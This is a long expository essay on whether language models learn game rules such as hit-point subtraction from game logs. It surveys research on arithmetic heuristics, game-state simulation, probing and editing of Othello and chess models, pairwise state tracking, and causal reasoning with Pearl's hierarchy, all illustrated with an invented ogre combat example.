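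Even so, the wording affected the results. The 8-billion-parameter model got 97% of the multiplications right as code, 75% as symbols and 65% as word problems. Naganna and colleagues then examined additions and subtractions that a model had answered correctly as code or as a word problem but wrongly as symbols. Copying the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run corrected more than 97% of the errors, while copying those of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the model uses the same circuit when it fails, but in a different state. However, these neurons are located where the model has already begun to form the answer, so the copying may simply have transferred the answer. The overlap in neurons between the three forms is a better reason to think that a model would use much the same neurons for "42 − 9 =" and for the ogre problem.

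### When heuristics amount to a rule

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use something between a robust algorithm and memorised answers. In the ogre example, we have to decide whether to call that knowing how to subtract.

The bag of heuristics is certainly not a lookup table, because only about 3,200 neurons are important for subtraction, while there are about 500,000 subtractions with whole numbers from 0 to 1,000 and a result of at least 0. That is one neuron for every 157 problems. Nor is the bag a shortcut like "write a smaller number". A neuron that favours results between 30 and 40 has to respond to 42 − 9 and 75 − 38 but not to 42 − 20, and only the difference between the two numbers separates these cases. Each heuristic captures a little of subtraction, and together they can determine the exact value.

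A system can follow a rule within a limited range even if it fails outside that range. A sceptic can object that a method should work for any numbers. Someone who learns written subtraction in school can subtract fifty-digit numbers slowly by the same steps, whereas a neuron for results between 150 and 180 is no use for results in the millions. This difference is real, but the schoolchild also relies on memorised facts, such as 12 − 9 = 3, and a pocket calculator fails when the numbers are too long for it, yet few people would conclude that either is unable to subtract.

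It seems most reasonable to judge a bag of heuristics by how many cases it covers. A bag that responds to both numbers and gives the right answer for every pair up to 1,000 has the rule for that range. The bags that Nikankin and colleagues examined approximate the rule well but don't meet this standard, because they make errors that look arbitrary in terms of subtraction.

None of this shows whether the model knows the hit-point mechanic. Given the right two numbers, a bag of heuristics would do fine on most of the seven logs. The arithmetic in the goblin log is easy, but the model has to work out that the 9 damage has nothing to do with the ogre. The studies of short sums don't test that step, because their problems already include the right two numbers and the minus sign.

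### What Dungeons & Dragons records can test

Real game records contain misses, healing and several creatures at once, so they seem the natural place to look for the rest of the hit-point mechanic. Callison-Burch, Tomar and colleagues (2022), in *Dungeons and Dragons as a Dialog Challenge for Artificial Intelligence*, collected 896 campaigns from a web forum where people play by posting their moves. The posts contain 58 million words and more than 500,000 dice rolls. The researchers trained a version of LaMDA, a Google language model with 64 billion parameters, to read the game so far and fill in facts about its current state, such as each character's class and whether a fight was going on.

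The model got 82% of these facts right on average, compared with 73% for always giving the most common answer. It got every fact right in 58% of turns. It correctly identified whether the players were in combat 82% of the time, which was worse than the 89% for always giving the most common answer.

We can learn little about hit points from these figures, because the records don't include hit points. The forum keeps no official game state, so Callison-Burch and colleagues used simple rules to guess it. For example, they took a character's class to be the one its player mentioned most often, and assumed that combat lasted as long as people kept making attack rolls. These rules were themselves shortcuts, so a match with the resulting labels couldn't show whether the model was following the game or reproducing the rules.

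*FIREBALL*, the later collection by Zhu and colleagues, solves the labelling problem because the program Avrae records the true HP before and after each command. But its two tasks are turning a player's words into a game command and narrating the result, and neither requires the model to give the new HP. In the first task, a version of GPT-3 trained on 30,000 examples wrote commands that Avrae could run 73% of the time when its input included the game state, and 24% of the time when it didn't. With the game state, the model could also use hit points to choose targets. When asked to cast a fireball at the injured enemies, it targeted only those that had lost HP.

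That requires the model to compare numbers it is given, which is a useful part of knowing what HP are for. Updating HP is a different skill. *FIREBALL* contains what a test of updating would need, including attacks that miss and spells that hit several creatures. A researcher could hide the updated HP value and ask a model for it.

In *An Initial Design for Generative Game Mechanics via LLM Function Emulation*, Spendlove and Kline had a language model set the damage instead. In their dungeon game, Llama 3.3 reads short descriptions of a knight and an enemy, describes the clash, and rates the damage to each with a word from NONE to FATAL. Ordinary code converts the word into a share of the victim's health and subtracts it. They chose words because they doubted that a language model's number tokens reliably represent size.

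Over ten runs per scenario, the knight usually did heavy damage to a weak goblin and took the most damage from a stone giant. A badly wounded knight did less damage and took more. But replacing a short knife with a huge dragon-slaying sword didn't have the expected effect. Spendlove and Kline also noticed that the knight never did zero damage and never took more than a medium amount. They read this as a design decision by the model to favour the player. A simpler explanation for the knight never doing zero damage is that their prompt listed only LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH as options, leaving out NONE.

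This game has no correct amount of damage, so nobody can say that the model broke the rule. The outcomes only have to look sensible, and a model can produce such outcomes with a shortcut, by roughly associating stronger enemies with more damage.

### Models as game simulators

In a stricter test, the model receives a full game state and an action and must predict the exact next state. Wang, Todd and colleagues ran this test on GPT-4 in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024), using 31 text games about everyday science tasks, such as filling a cup at a sink. They drew about 3,000 test steps from 76,369 recorded ones and gave GPT-4 the state, the action and usually a description of the rules.

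When something in the game should have changed, GPT-4 got the whole next state right at most 59.9% of the time. Its accuracy was up to 77.1% on the direct effects of an action, such as a tap turning on, and up to 49.7% on changes that happen by themselves, such as the cup under the tap filling up. In the ogre's case, an arrow wound would be a direct effect, and losing 3 HP to poison every turn would be a change that happens by itself. The errors were concentrated in properties that need arithmetic, like temperature, or common sense and scientific knowledge. GPT-4 handled simple on-or-off properties well.

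Errors also compound over multiple steps. Wang and colleagues calculate that a simulator with 59.9% accuracy per step would be right after ten steps less than 1% of the time. On the five games where GPT-4 did worst, four of the researchers averaged 80%, while GPT-4 averaged 49%. This gap probably overstates the difference between people and the model, because the researchers knew the project well and the games were chosen for GPT-4's poor results.

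These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) tested four newer models on 35 games, including chess, checkers and versions of Pac-Man and Snake. The games come from public collections that give the rules in a formal language, where every fact about the next state has to follow from a stated rule. A program can therefore compute the correct state exactly, and a model's answer counts only if it lists every fact in that state and no others.

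Some versions also replaced names like "cell" and "capture" with random strings, and others replaced them with unrelated everyday words such as "chair" and "forest". The rules stayed the same. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct states, averaged over the games.

| Model | One step | Five steps | Five steps, random strings | Five steps, unrelated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.6 | 73.4 | 64.3 | 52.3 |
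| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.6 | 59.1 | 41.1 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80.6 | 38.9 | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3 | 13.3 | 5.9 | 0.1 |

Shortcuts like those in the ogre table can't easily explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's one-step figure. A chess position has dozens of facts, and a model with only a rough sense of what usually happens would get at least one wrong most of the time. The figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-4's 59.9%, because the games differ and formal rules require less common sense. Still, it is a large improvement on the results researchers reported two years earlier.

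The model was less accurate on longer sequences. If errors at each step were independent, 95.6% accuracy per step would give about 80% after five steps, somewhat more than the 73.4% the model achieved. In the five-step task, the model also had to work out the starting position from the rules and track the intermediate states without correction. A model has to do the same when a fight log gives the ogre's HP only at the end.

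Świechowski and colleagues call the effect of the renaming mild, and take it as evidence that strong models can reason from the rules without familiar words. That description fits Gemini 2.5 Pro but hardly fits GPT-OSS, which fell from 39% to 8% with random strings and to 1% with unrelated words. Gemini's disadvantage also grew with the length of the game. With neutral placeholders like "term1" in the rules, it was 9 points worse after one step and 18 points worse after ten. So the models relied on what the words usually mean as well as on the rules. People would probably also struggle with an ogre that has "42 chair" and takes "9 forest", so a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a model lacks the rule, though a drop to almost nothing does suggest that it relied mostly on the familiar words.

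Some of the errors resemble that of the model that writes 45 despite a house rule. In one game, about farmers, common sense suggests that a player who buys or grows one kind of goods loses any other kind, but the description lacks the two rules that would require this. The two Gemini models applied the missing rules anyway. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro directly whether the description contained mistakes, it pointed out the gap, so it could evidently distinguish the written rules from the expected ones it had simulated. In another game, which allows movement in only four directions, models proposed diagonal moves.

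Gemini 2.5 Pro also did worse in games where rules depend on other rules several layers down. The correlation between its accuracy and the greatest depth of the rules for the next state was −0.53. This is a reason to include combined cases in the ogre test, such as half damage with temporary HP, where one rule applies to the result of another.

All four models date from 2024 or 2025 and developers have released stronger ones since, so these scores don't show the limit of what models can do in late 2026. The Gemini models had also been through post-training, so a small model trained on game records alone would be a cleaner test of next-token prediction. A hobby project, *ptcg-gpt*, trained such a model, a 30-million-parameter network that predicts the next event in recorded games of the Pokémon card game, where the cards also have hit points. The project's page lists a low loss for predicting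 the next card and event type, but no separate score for HP.

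## Keeping track of the state of the game

The ogre log gives the old HP and the damage in neighbouring sentences, so a model can find both numbers without tracking anything. Most fights are less convenient. Several creatures take part, and many turns can pass between one mention of a creature's HP and the next, as in this invented log:

> The ogre has 42 HP, the goblin has 12 HP and the knight has 30 HP. The arrow hits the ogre for 9 damage. The ogre hits the knight for 12 damage. The knight hits the goblin for 5 damage. A potion heals the knight for 6 HP. The knight hits the ogre for 8 damage. The ogre now has __ HP.

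The answer is 25. It would be 24 if the last sentence had named the knight, and 7 if it had named the goblin. A model can't determine in advance which creature the last sentence will name, so it needs information about all three.

One way to have it ready is to keep a running record and update it after every event:

| After this event | Ogre | Goblin | Knight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 42 | 12 | 30 |
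| Arrow hits the ogre for 9 | 33 | 12 | 30 |
| Ogre hits the knight for 12 | 33 | 12 | 18 |
| Knight hits the goblin for 5 | 33 | 7 | 18 |
| Potion heals the knight for 6 | 33 | 7 | 24 |
| Knight hits the ogre for 8 | 25 | 7 | 24 |

Alternatively, the model can compute the ogre's HP only when it reaches the blank, by looking back for every event that affected the ogre and combining them. The model then doesn't need to keep a record in the meantime, but the order of events can matter. Suppose the ogre's maximum is 45 HP and a potion heals it for 20 between the two hits. In order, the events take the ogre from 42 HP to 33, then to the maximum of 45, then to 37. Adding up all the damage and healing first would give 45.

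Keeping a running record of HP is harder for a transformer than for a person with a pencil. Each layer works only from the one below. If each new HP value requires the previous one, every event uses at least one layer, so a fight with 100 events needs at least 100 layers. A chatbot that writes out each intermediate value before it answers avoids this limit, because the record is then in the text.

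### Reading HP from the activations

To look for a record inside a model, researchers use a probe, a small classifier that they train to read a fact from the activations. For the ogre's HP, they would run the model on thousands of logs and save the activations from one layer at one position, such as the full stop after each event. An ordinary program would compute the true HP at each of those points. The researchers would then train the probe to get from the saved activations to the true HP, without changing the language model's own weights. If *a* is the list of activations, the simplest kind of probe computes a score for every possible HP value *v*,

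score(*v*) = *w*ᵥ · *a* + *b*ᵥ

where the probe's training sets the list of weights *w*ᵥ and the number *b*ᵥ. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Finally, the researchers test the probe on logs that it has not seen.

High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the HP in a form the probe can extract, but the model may not have learned to track the HP. Even an untrained network with random weights preserves some information about the text, so researchers compare the probe with one trained on such a network. A powerful probe might also calculate the HP itself from the 42 and the 9. Many researchers therefore prefer linear probes like the one above, which can do little calculation.

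A linear probe can recover a hit point total that the model never computed, because subtraction is linear. If the activations hold 42 hit points and 9 damage as separate quantities, the probe can subtract them and output 33. Including misses, half damage and the minimum of 0 would make the test stricter, because no single linear formula covers them.

### Changing the value from 42 to 20

A probe can find a value that the model never uses. To check, researchers change the value and see whether the prediction changes with it. For example, after the model processes "The ogre has 42 HP", a researcher edits the activations so that the probe reads 20. With a linear probe, the researcher can do this by adding a multiple of *w*₂₀ and subtracting a multiple of *w*₄₂. The model then processes "The arrow hits for 9 damage. The ogre now has", while the earlier text still contains the number 42.

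If the model now predicts 11, it has subtracted the damage from the edited value. If it still predicts 33, it may not use that value, or the edit may have missed another copy of the 42 that attention can still fetch. So 11 is stronger evidence that the model keeps a record of hit points than 33 is that it doesn't. Any other output suggests that the edit damaged the computation. A random edit of the same size is a useful comparison, because it should leave the answer at 33.

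### Beakers and text adventures

None of the experiments below used hit points, but some used something similar. Those from 2021 to 2024 are now dated, and their models were small by current standards.

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) started with BART and T5, which had learned from ordinary text by restoring removed or scrambled passages. They then trained the models to predict the next entry in records from Alchemy and TextWorld. An Alchemy record states what each beaker holds, then gives instructions written by people for draining, pouring and mixing the coloured liquids. Draining 2 units from a beaker is a lot like dealing 2 damage. TextWorld generates text adventures, in which a sentence such as "You pick up the key" can imply that a chest is now empty without mentioning the chest.

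A linear probe partly recovered the state from the models' activations. It read each beaker's final contents from the activations at the words that had introduced that beaker. This is possible because, in the part of BART and T5 that reads the text, a word's activations can draw on later words as well as earlier ones, unlike in the models behind today's chatbots. With T5, the probe got 75.5% of the beakers right, compared with 64.9% for an untrained network and 62.7% for assuming that nothing had changed. It got every beaker right in only 14.3% of cases. In TextWorld, it recovered the whole state 53.8% of the time, compared with 9.7% for assuming no change.

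The edit combined two texts with the same opening statement. In one, the first beaker is then emptied, and in the other, the second is. Li, Nye and Andreas took the activations from the first text and replaced only those for the second beaker with the ones from the other text. Neither text described both beakers as empty, but 75.4% of the instructions T5 generated after the edit made sense if both were, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% after the two unedited texts. In a fight, the equivalent would be to combine the activations from a log in which the ogre dies with those from one in which the goblin dies, and find that neither creature attacks again in the model's continuation.

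This result gives some support to the idea of a record, but the edit only tested whether a beaker was empty. A model could pass a test like this by recording only whether the ogre is dead or alive, without recording whether it has 33 hit points or 25. The researchers also leave open whether the model's wrong predictions come from errors in its record or from something else.

### Othello and chess

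Board games allow a stricter test, because researchers always know the exact state of the game even though the record of moves never describes it. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed chess for this purpose and noted that, with suitable notation, researchers can use ordinary prompts to test how well a model tracks the board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked inside a model trained on Othello. Players of this game place discs on a 64-square board and flip any line of opposing discs they trap between two of their own. A game's transcript lists only the squares where players placed discs, but each move can change many other squares, much as one fireball can hurt a whole group of creatures. The researchers trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves.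 The network received only the transcripts, with no rules and no board.

The model's top prediction was illegal just 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li, Hopkins and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves. A two-layer probe of the model's activations identified what was on a square with an error of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for an untrained network. Linear probes had errors above 20%.

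The researchers then edited the activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the changed board, counting both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it left out. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. This second result is the strongest part of the evidence, because the model could not have seen a game that led to one of those boards.

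In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that the earlier linear probes had failed because they looked for black and white discs, while the network represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right up to 99.6% of the time. Editing also became simpler. Adding one list of numbers to the activations in each layer cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

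A probe can fail because researchers looked for the wrong representation. A model of game logs might represent the ogre's HP as a share of its maximum, or as the number of ordinary hits it can still survive. A linear probe for the exact HP could then do badly even though the model was tracking the ogre's health.

Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct list of legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, so the model doesn't always work out the whole board first. This became more common towards the end, when few squares are empty and each is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler method may be good enough. Yet edits to the model's record of the board still worked late in the game, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The three researchers suggest that the network contains several circuits for the same job,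 which would allow it to use a shortcut while still keeping a record of the board.

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a 50-million-parameter network on 16 million chess games between people, which are less tidy data than random Othello games. The network was trained to predict each transcript one character at a time. The network's moves were legal 99.8% of the time. A linear probe identified the contents of a square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network.

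For the edit, Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move and deleted it from the activations without changing the transcript. On a board without that piece, only 40.5% of the unedited model's moves were legal, and most of the illegal ones were attempts to move the missing piece. After the edit, 92.0% were legal. In one example Karvonen shows, however, deleting a pawn also made the other pawns harder to make out.

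The chess network also learned about the players' skill. A probe could distinguish games by weak players from games by strong ones with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding a "high skill" direction to the activations raised the network's win rate against a chess program from 16.7% to 43.2%. Skill is useful for predicting moves because good and bad players make different ones. A model of D&D logs might similarly keep track of how carefully a Dungeon Master subtracts hit points.

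### The Othello claim on larger models

Othello-GPT was a single small network built for one purpose, but similar results have been reported for other models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned to play and learned the layout of the board. The board features in different models were very similar, and a method that uses no labelled examples matched them with up to 99% accuracy.

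Yuan and Søgaard call this considerably stronger evidence than the earlier work provided. It is certainly broader, but similarity between models is evidence about what they represent, not about whether they use it. Models that learn from the same move sequences might also end up alike partly because they share that data. The edits to Othello-GPT remain the better evidence on whether a model uses what it represents.

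### Combining events in pairs

These experiments do not show how a model gets from a list of events to a state. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied this with a task like the game in which someone shuffles cups on a table. The model receives a sequence of up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and must give the order of the objects after each one. The researchers mainly used Pythia, a family of pretrained language models, and trained it further on 900,000 such sequences.

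They considered several methods a model might use and worked out how each would show up in experiments. A model that simulated the shuffles one at a time would need another layer for each shuffle, so the length of sequence for which a probe could find the correct order would grow steadily with each layer. Instead, that length roughly doubled with each layer. Replacing activations from one run with those from another gave a matching pattern. The results fit a method in which the model combines neighbouring shuffles into one, then combines those combinations, and so on. Seven rounds of doubling are enough for 100 shuffles, since 2⁷ is 128.

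This is neither a running record nor a calculation left to the end. The model builds up summaries of stretches of the sequence, each of which says how that stretch would change any starting order. Something similar would work for hit points. Plain damage is easy to combine, as hits for 9 and 8 amount to one hit for 17. Healing with a maximum looks harder, but a stretch of fight still has a short summary. Suppose that a creature with a maximum of 45 HP takes 9 damage and then gets 20 HP back, and that healing also works on a creature at 0. Whatever its HP *h* was before,

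new HP = min(45, max(20, *h* + 11))

A creature at 42 ends at 45, and one at 5 falls to 0 and ends at 20. Any sequence of hits and healing can be reduced in this way to three numbers: a shift, a lower limit and an upper limit. A model could therefore combine the events of a long fight in a few layers and apply the result to the starting HP, but it is unknown whether any model does this.

Some of the models that Li, Guo and Andreas trained also used a partial answer that is easy to compute. Every rearrangement amounts to either an odd or an even number of swaps, and knowing which rules out half of the possible final orders. These models worked this out in early layers and the rest of the answer in later ones. For the ogre, the equivalent is to count the hits with odd damage. An ogre that started at 42 HP and took hits for 9 and 8 must have an odd number of HP left, and a model could work that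 out without knowing that the number is 25.

Both kinds of model were almost perfect on sequences up to about the length of those in training, and both got much worse beyond some cutoff. The ones that used the odd-or-even step generally did worse on longer sequences. Which method a model learned depended heavily on its design and starting weights, and sometimes only on the order of the training examples. So two models with the same score on fights of ordinary length could fail at different points in a long one.

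The researchers found the patterns that the pairwise method would produce, but they caution that other methods might produce them too. They also trained the models on the correct state after every shuffle, which ordinary text seldom provides, and they don't know whether language models use the same mechanism to follow a story.

### Wrong maps behind right directions

There are equally detailed arguments against reading too much into such results. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for Manhattan taxi rides, generated from real pickup and dropoff points. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The models' next turn was valid nearly 100% of the time, they usually found the shortest route, and their activations appeared to encode the taxi's current location.

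The researchers then reconstructed the map implied by each model's directions. The maps looked little like Manhattan, with some streets running in physically impossible directions and others passing over one another. When the researchers forced the models to take detours, the models could no longer reliably find a route.

Vafa and colleagues use a simplified game of Connect-4 to explain how directions can be almost perfect when the map is so bad. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal if the column still has room. Suppose each column holds 1,000 discs. A predictor that ignores all previous moves and gives the seven columns equal probability names a legal move in more than 99% of positions. The number of discs in each column rarely affects which moves are legal next, so checking the next move rarely tests whether a predictor keeps track of that number.

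A fight log can hide a model's errors in the same way. Suppose a log reports hits and deaths but never HP, and two ogres, one with 33 HP and one with 34, each take hits for 11. The log can read the same for both until the third hit, which kills the first ogre and leaves the second with 1 HP. A model that had confused 33 with 34 would make no mistake in its predictions until then.

Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations, in two ways. If two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both. For example, the same things can happen next to an ogre that fell from 42 to 33 and one that fell from 40 to 33. If two sequences lead to different states, some continuations are possible after only one of them, such as the ogre surviving a third hit for 11, and the model should allow those only after that sequence. In all three areas they studied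 (taxi routes, Othello and logic puzzles), they found world models much less coherent by these measures than the usual tests had suggested.

The criticism is weaker when a log prints the HP after every hit. An HP of 33 and an HP of 34 then lead to different next tokens immediately, so the ordinary loss penalises a model that confuses them. Vafa and colleagues also prove that a model has recovered the whole system if its set of possible next tokens is exactly right after every sequence. A model whose next tokens are only nearly right can still have a nonsensical map, as happened in Manhattan.

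### Chess models under attack

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, looked for failures more aggressively. They trained 24 chess models, each with 86 million parameters, on various sets of random games and games by skilled players. Those trained on the largest sets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time in ordinary tests. The researchers asked whether any model was sound, meaning that its top choice is legal after every legal sequence of moves.

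A program played against each model to find a counterexample. At each turn, it chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. None of the 24 models was sound. The table shows how often three setups led to an illegal move, over 1,000 games each. All three used models trained only to predict the next token.

| Training games and opening | Opponent plays random legal moves | Opponent seeks illegal replies |
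|---|---|---|
| 10 million random games, familiar opening | 67.3% | 97.2% |
| 16 million human games, familiar opening | 10.7% | about 38.5% |
| 16 million human games, 60 random moves first | 49.5% | 86.4% |

The model trained on human games looks fairly robust unless the game starts from a strange position. Balogh and Jelasity think that it steers play back towards familiar kinds of position because it has learned to predict good moves as well as legal ones. They also found that many models became extremely unreliable once a game went past 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. This fits the cutoff that Li, Guo and Andreas found with shuffles. A program that follows the rules of chess would not fail just because a game reached move 151, just as one that subtracts damage from hit points would not fail because a fight went on longer.

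Balogh and Jelasity then tested whether the models use the board that a probe reads. If a model chooses its moves using that board, it should make illegal moves in positions where the probe is wrong. So they had the opponent choose moves that made the probe as wrong as possible. The model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 54.1% of these games, less often than when the opponent played at random. When the model trained on human games made an illegal move under this attack, the move would have been legal on the probe's board only 19.3% of the time. In most cases, then, the model made a move that was illegal even on the probe's board.

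Balogh and Jelasity also compared two directions in the activations, one that would most improve the probe's reading and one that would most improve the next-token prediction. The two were almost perpendicular in every model. Training a model to report the board alongside its moves barely affected soundness. They conclude that in most of the models, the board states that probes extract have no causal role in predicting the next token.

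### How both sets of results can hold

That conclusion may not contradict Karvonen's finding that changing the board inside a chess model changes its moves, because the two experiments examined different layers. Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, where the only step left is to turn the activations into scores for tokens. Karvonen's probes were most accurate at layer 12 of 16, and the most effective edits to Othello-GPT began halfway through the network. A model may use the board in its middle layers to find a move, then carry unused traces of the board to the last layer. In the ogre example, the model would already have computed the 33 by the last layer, so editing the 42 there should have no effect, even in a model that subtracts perfectly.

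Balogh and Jelasity inferred the lack of a causal role from attacks and from the angle between the two directions, whereas Karvonen edited the activations directly. Two directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular anyway. Karvonen's edits are more convincing on the narrow question of whether a model uses its record of the board. The findings about the last layer are still a good reason not to assume that whatever a probe can read must matter.

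Arguments about layers don't explain away the failures under attack. But those failures are compatible with the results of the edits, because a model can use an unreliable record, just as a person can keep score on paper and sometimes forget a hit. The edits show that changing the record usually changes the prediction in the right way on the positions that researchers tried, but not that the model updates the record correctly after every possible sequence. Karvonen's edited model still made illegal moves 8% of the time.

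Such lapses also add up over a long game, as they did for the game simulators. If a model gets 99.9% of HP updates right and its errors are independent, about one in ten fights with 100 updates will still contain a mistake. An opponent who looks for the model's weak spots will find them much more often than that. The several circuits that Nanda and colleagues describe may explain some of the unevenness, if a model relies on its record in some positions and on a simpler method in others.

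The training data matter too, but variety alone isn't enough. Othello-GPT learned from random games, which cover strange positions as well as sensible ones, and the taxi models that failed on detours seem to provide a contrast. But the chess models also trained on random games, and they failed very easily. Chess has more complicated rules than Othello, and 10 million games cover a tiny part of what can happen in it.

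Hit points follow a much simpler rule than either game, so a good record of them is easier to learn. On this evidence, a model trained on enough varied logs could plausibly track each creature's HP usably well in ordinary fights, but lose track in very long fights or with odd combinations of healing, half damage and temporary HP. To test this, researchers could make the edit from 42 to 20 early in a fight and let ten more events follow before the blank. If the answer is still 22 too low whenever HP never reaches a limit, the model has carried the edited value through the fight.

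## Knowing what causes what

A model that tracks the ogre's HP through a long fight can give the number after each event in the log. A player choosing between shooting an arrow and drinking a potion also needs to know what the number would be after events that may never happen. That takes causal knowledge, which predicting logs well doesn't automatically provide.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

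The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, which he summarises in *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*. The first, association, covers what we can infer about one thing from seeing another. The second, intervention, covers what happens if we do something. The third, counterfactuals, covers what would have happened if things had gone differently.

| Level | A question about hit points |
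|---|---|
| Association | The ogre has just dropped from 42 HP to 33. How likely is it that an arrow hit it? |
| Intervention | If the Dungeon Master makes the next arrow miss, how many HP will the ogre have? |
| Counterfactual | The arrow hit, and the ogre has 33 HP. How many would it have if the arrow had missed? |

In Pearl's notation, an association is *P*(*y* | *x*), the probability of *y* given that we observe *x*. An intervention is *P*(*y* | do(*x*)), where "do" means that somebody sets *x* from outside. A counterfactual is *P*(*y*ₓ | *x*′, *y*′), the probability that *y* would have happened with *x*, given that *x*′ and *y*′ actually happened.

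Anyone who can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about interventions and associations, but not the other way round. Sales figures at the current price don't show how customers would react if the price doubled. And a drug trial can't show how the patients who took the drug would have done without it, because nobody can rerun the trial on them. Computer games are a rare exception, because a program can restore the state before the arrow was fired, keep every dice roll and change only whether the arrow hits. Researchers can therefore compute the right answer to a counterfactual about hit points.

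*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) places ordinary supervised and unsupervised learning at the level of association, and reinforcement learning at the level of intervention. By this classification, next-token training on finished logs belongs at the level of association, because the model only has to estimate the probability of the next token given the text before it.

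### The mechanic as a structural equation

The hit-point mechanic becomes a small causal model if we read it as an instruction for computing one quantity from others:

new HP ← max(0, old HP − damage)

This is a structural equation, and the arrow symbol in it points from cause to effect. Ordinary algebra has no such direction, so if the ogre goes from 42 HP to 33, we can rearrange the formula and work out that the damage was 9. But if the Dungeon Master then crosses out the 33 and writes 20, that doesn't mean the arrow that hit the ogre did 22 damage.

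A structural causal model, as Bareinboim and colleagues define it, combines equations like this with background variables, whose values come from outside the model and follow some probability distribution. A single arrow needs three equations:

hit ← 1 if the attack roll is high enough, otherwise 0

damage ← hit × damage roll

new HP ← max(0, old HP − damage)

The background variables are the ogre's old HP and the two dice rolls. An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged. To make the arrow miss, we replace the equation for "hit" with hit ← 0.

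*A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) divides answering a counterfactual question into three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. Suppose that in the log the ogre had 42 HP, took 9 damage from an arrow and now has 33. Abduction uses these facts to infer the background variables, which are the old HP of 42 and the damage roll of 9. Action sets "hit" to 0, as if the arrow had missed. Prediction then recomputes the other equations, so the damage becomes 0 and the ogre keeps its 42 HP.

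A model could get this answer just by copying the 42. If arrows did only half damage to the ogre, it would have 38 HP, and the model couldn't get that answer by copying the 42.

Abduction matters more when the log is incomplete. If a log begins with an arrow that hits for 9 and leaves the ogre at 33 HP, the ogre must have had 42 before. But if a giant hits for 60 and the ogre drops to 0, the ogre could have had anywhere from 1 to 60 HP before. We can only say that it would have between 1 and 60 HP if the giant had missed. A model that confidently answers 60 has added the damage back to 0 and ignored the minimum of 0.

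### A potion that looks deadly

Association and intervention are easy to confuse when players' choices affect the data. For example, the logs might cover 200 fighters, half badly wounded and half healthy, where some of the 200 drink a healing potion before the next fight.

| Condition | Drank | Drinkers who survived | Did not drink | Non-drinkers who survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly wounded | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |
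| Healthy | 10 | 10 (100%) | 90 | 81 (90%) |
| All | 90 | 50 (56%) | 110 | 85 (77%) |

Drinkers survive less often overall, yet the potion helps both the badly wounded and the healthy. The overall figures mislead because most of the drinkers were already close to death. To estimate what the potion does, we can give the two conditions the same weight for drinkers as for non-drinkers, according to how common each condition is among all the fighters:

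*P*(survive | do(drink)) = Σ *P*(survive | drink, condition) × *P*(condition)

Since each condition applies to half the fighters, this gives 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 100% = 75% if everyone drinks. If nobody drinks, it gives 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 90% = 55%.

The unadjusted figures are still right for some predictions. If a log records only that a fighter drank a potion, a model predicting whether the fighter survives gets the lowest average loss by giving survival a probability of 56%. But a model that based advice on these predictions would advise players not to drink the potion.

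The error can also go the other way. In a medical example that Bareinboim and colleagues constructed, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if doctors gave the drug to everyone, only 25% would survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40% would. The doctors prescribe it mostly to patients with a certain symptom, which occurs only in people with a natural resistance to the disease. The drug helps those people and harms everyone else.

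Adjusting the potion figures depends on an assumption that can't be checked from the table. Suppose instead that the fighters decide at random whether to drink, that the log records their condition afterwards, and that the potion is cursed. It leaves 80 of the 90 drinkers badly wounded, compared with 20 of the 110 others. Every number in the table is the same, but the unadjusted 56% and 77% now correctly measure the potion's effect, and it causes more deaths than it prevents.

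A log that lists events in order would show whether the wounds came before the potion, but it might not reveal other causes. If fighters with good armour rarely drink potions, and the log doesn't record armour, the potion will look worse than it is even after the adjustment for wounds.

### Why prediction does not settle the effects of actions

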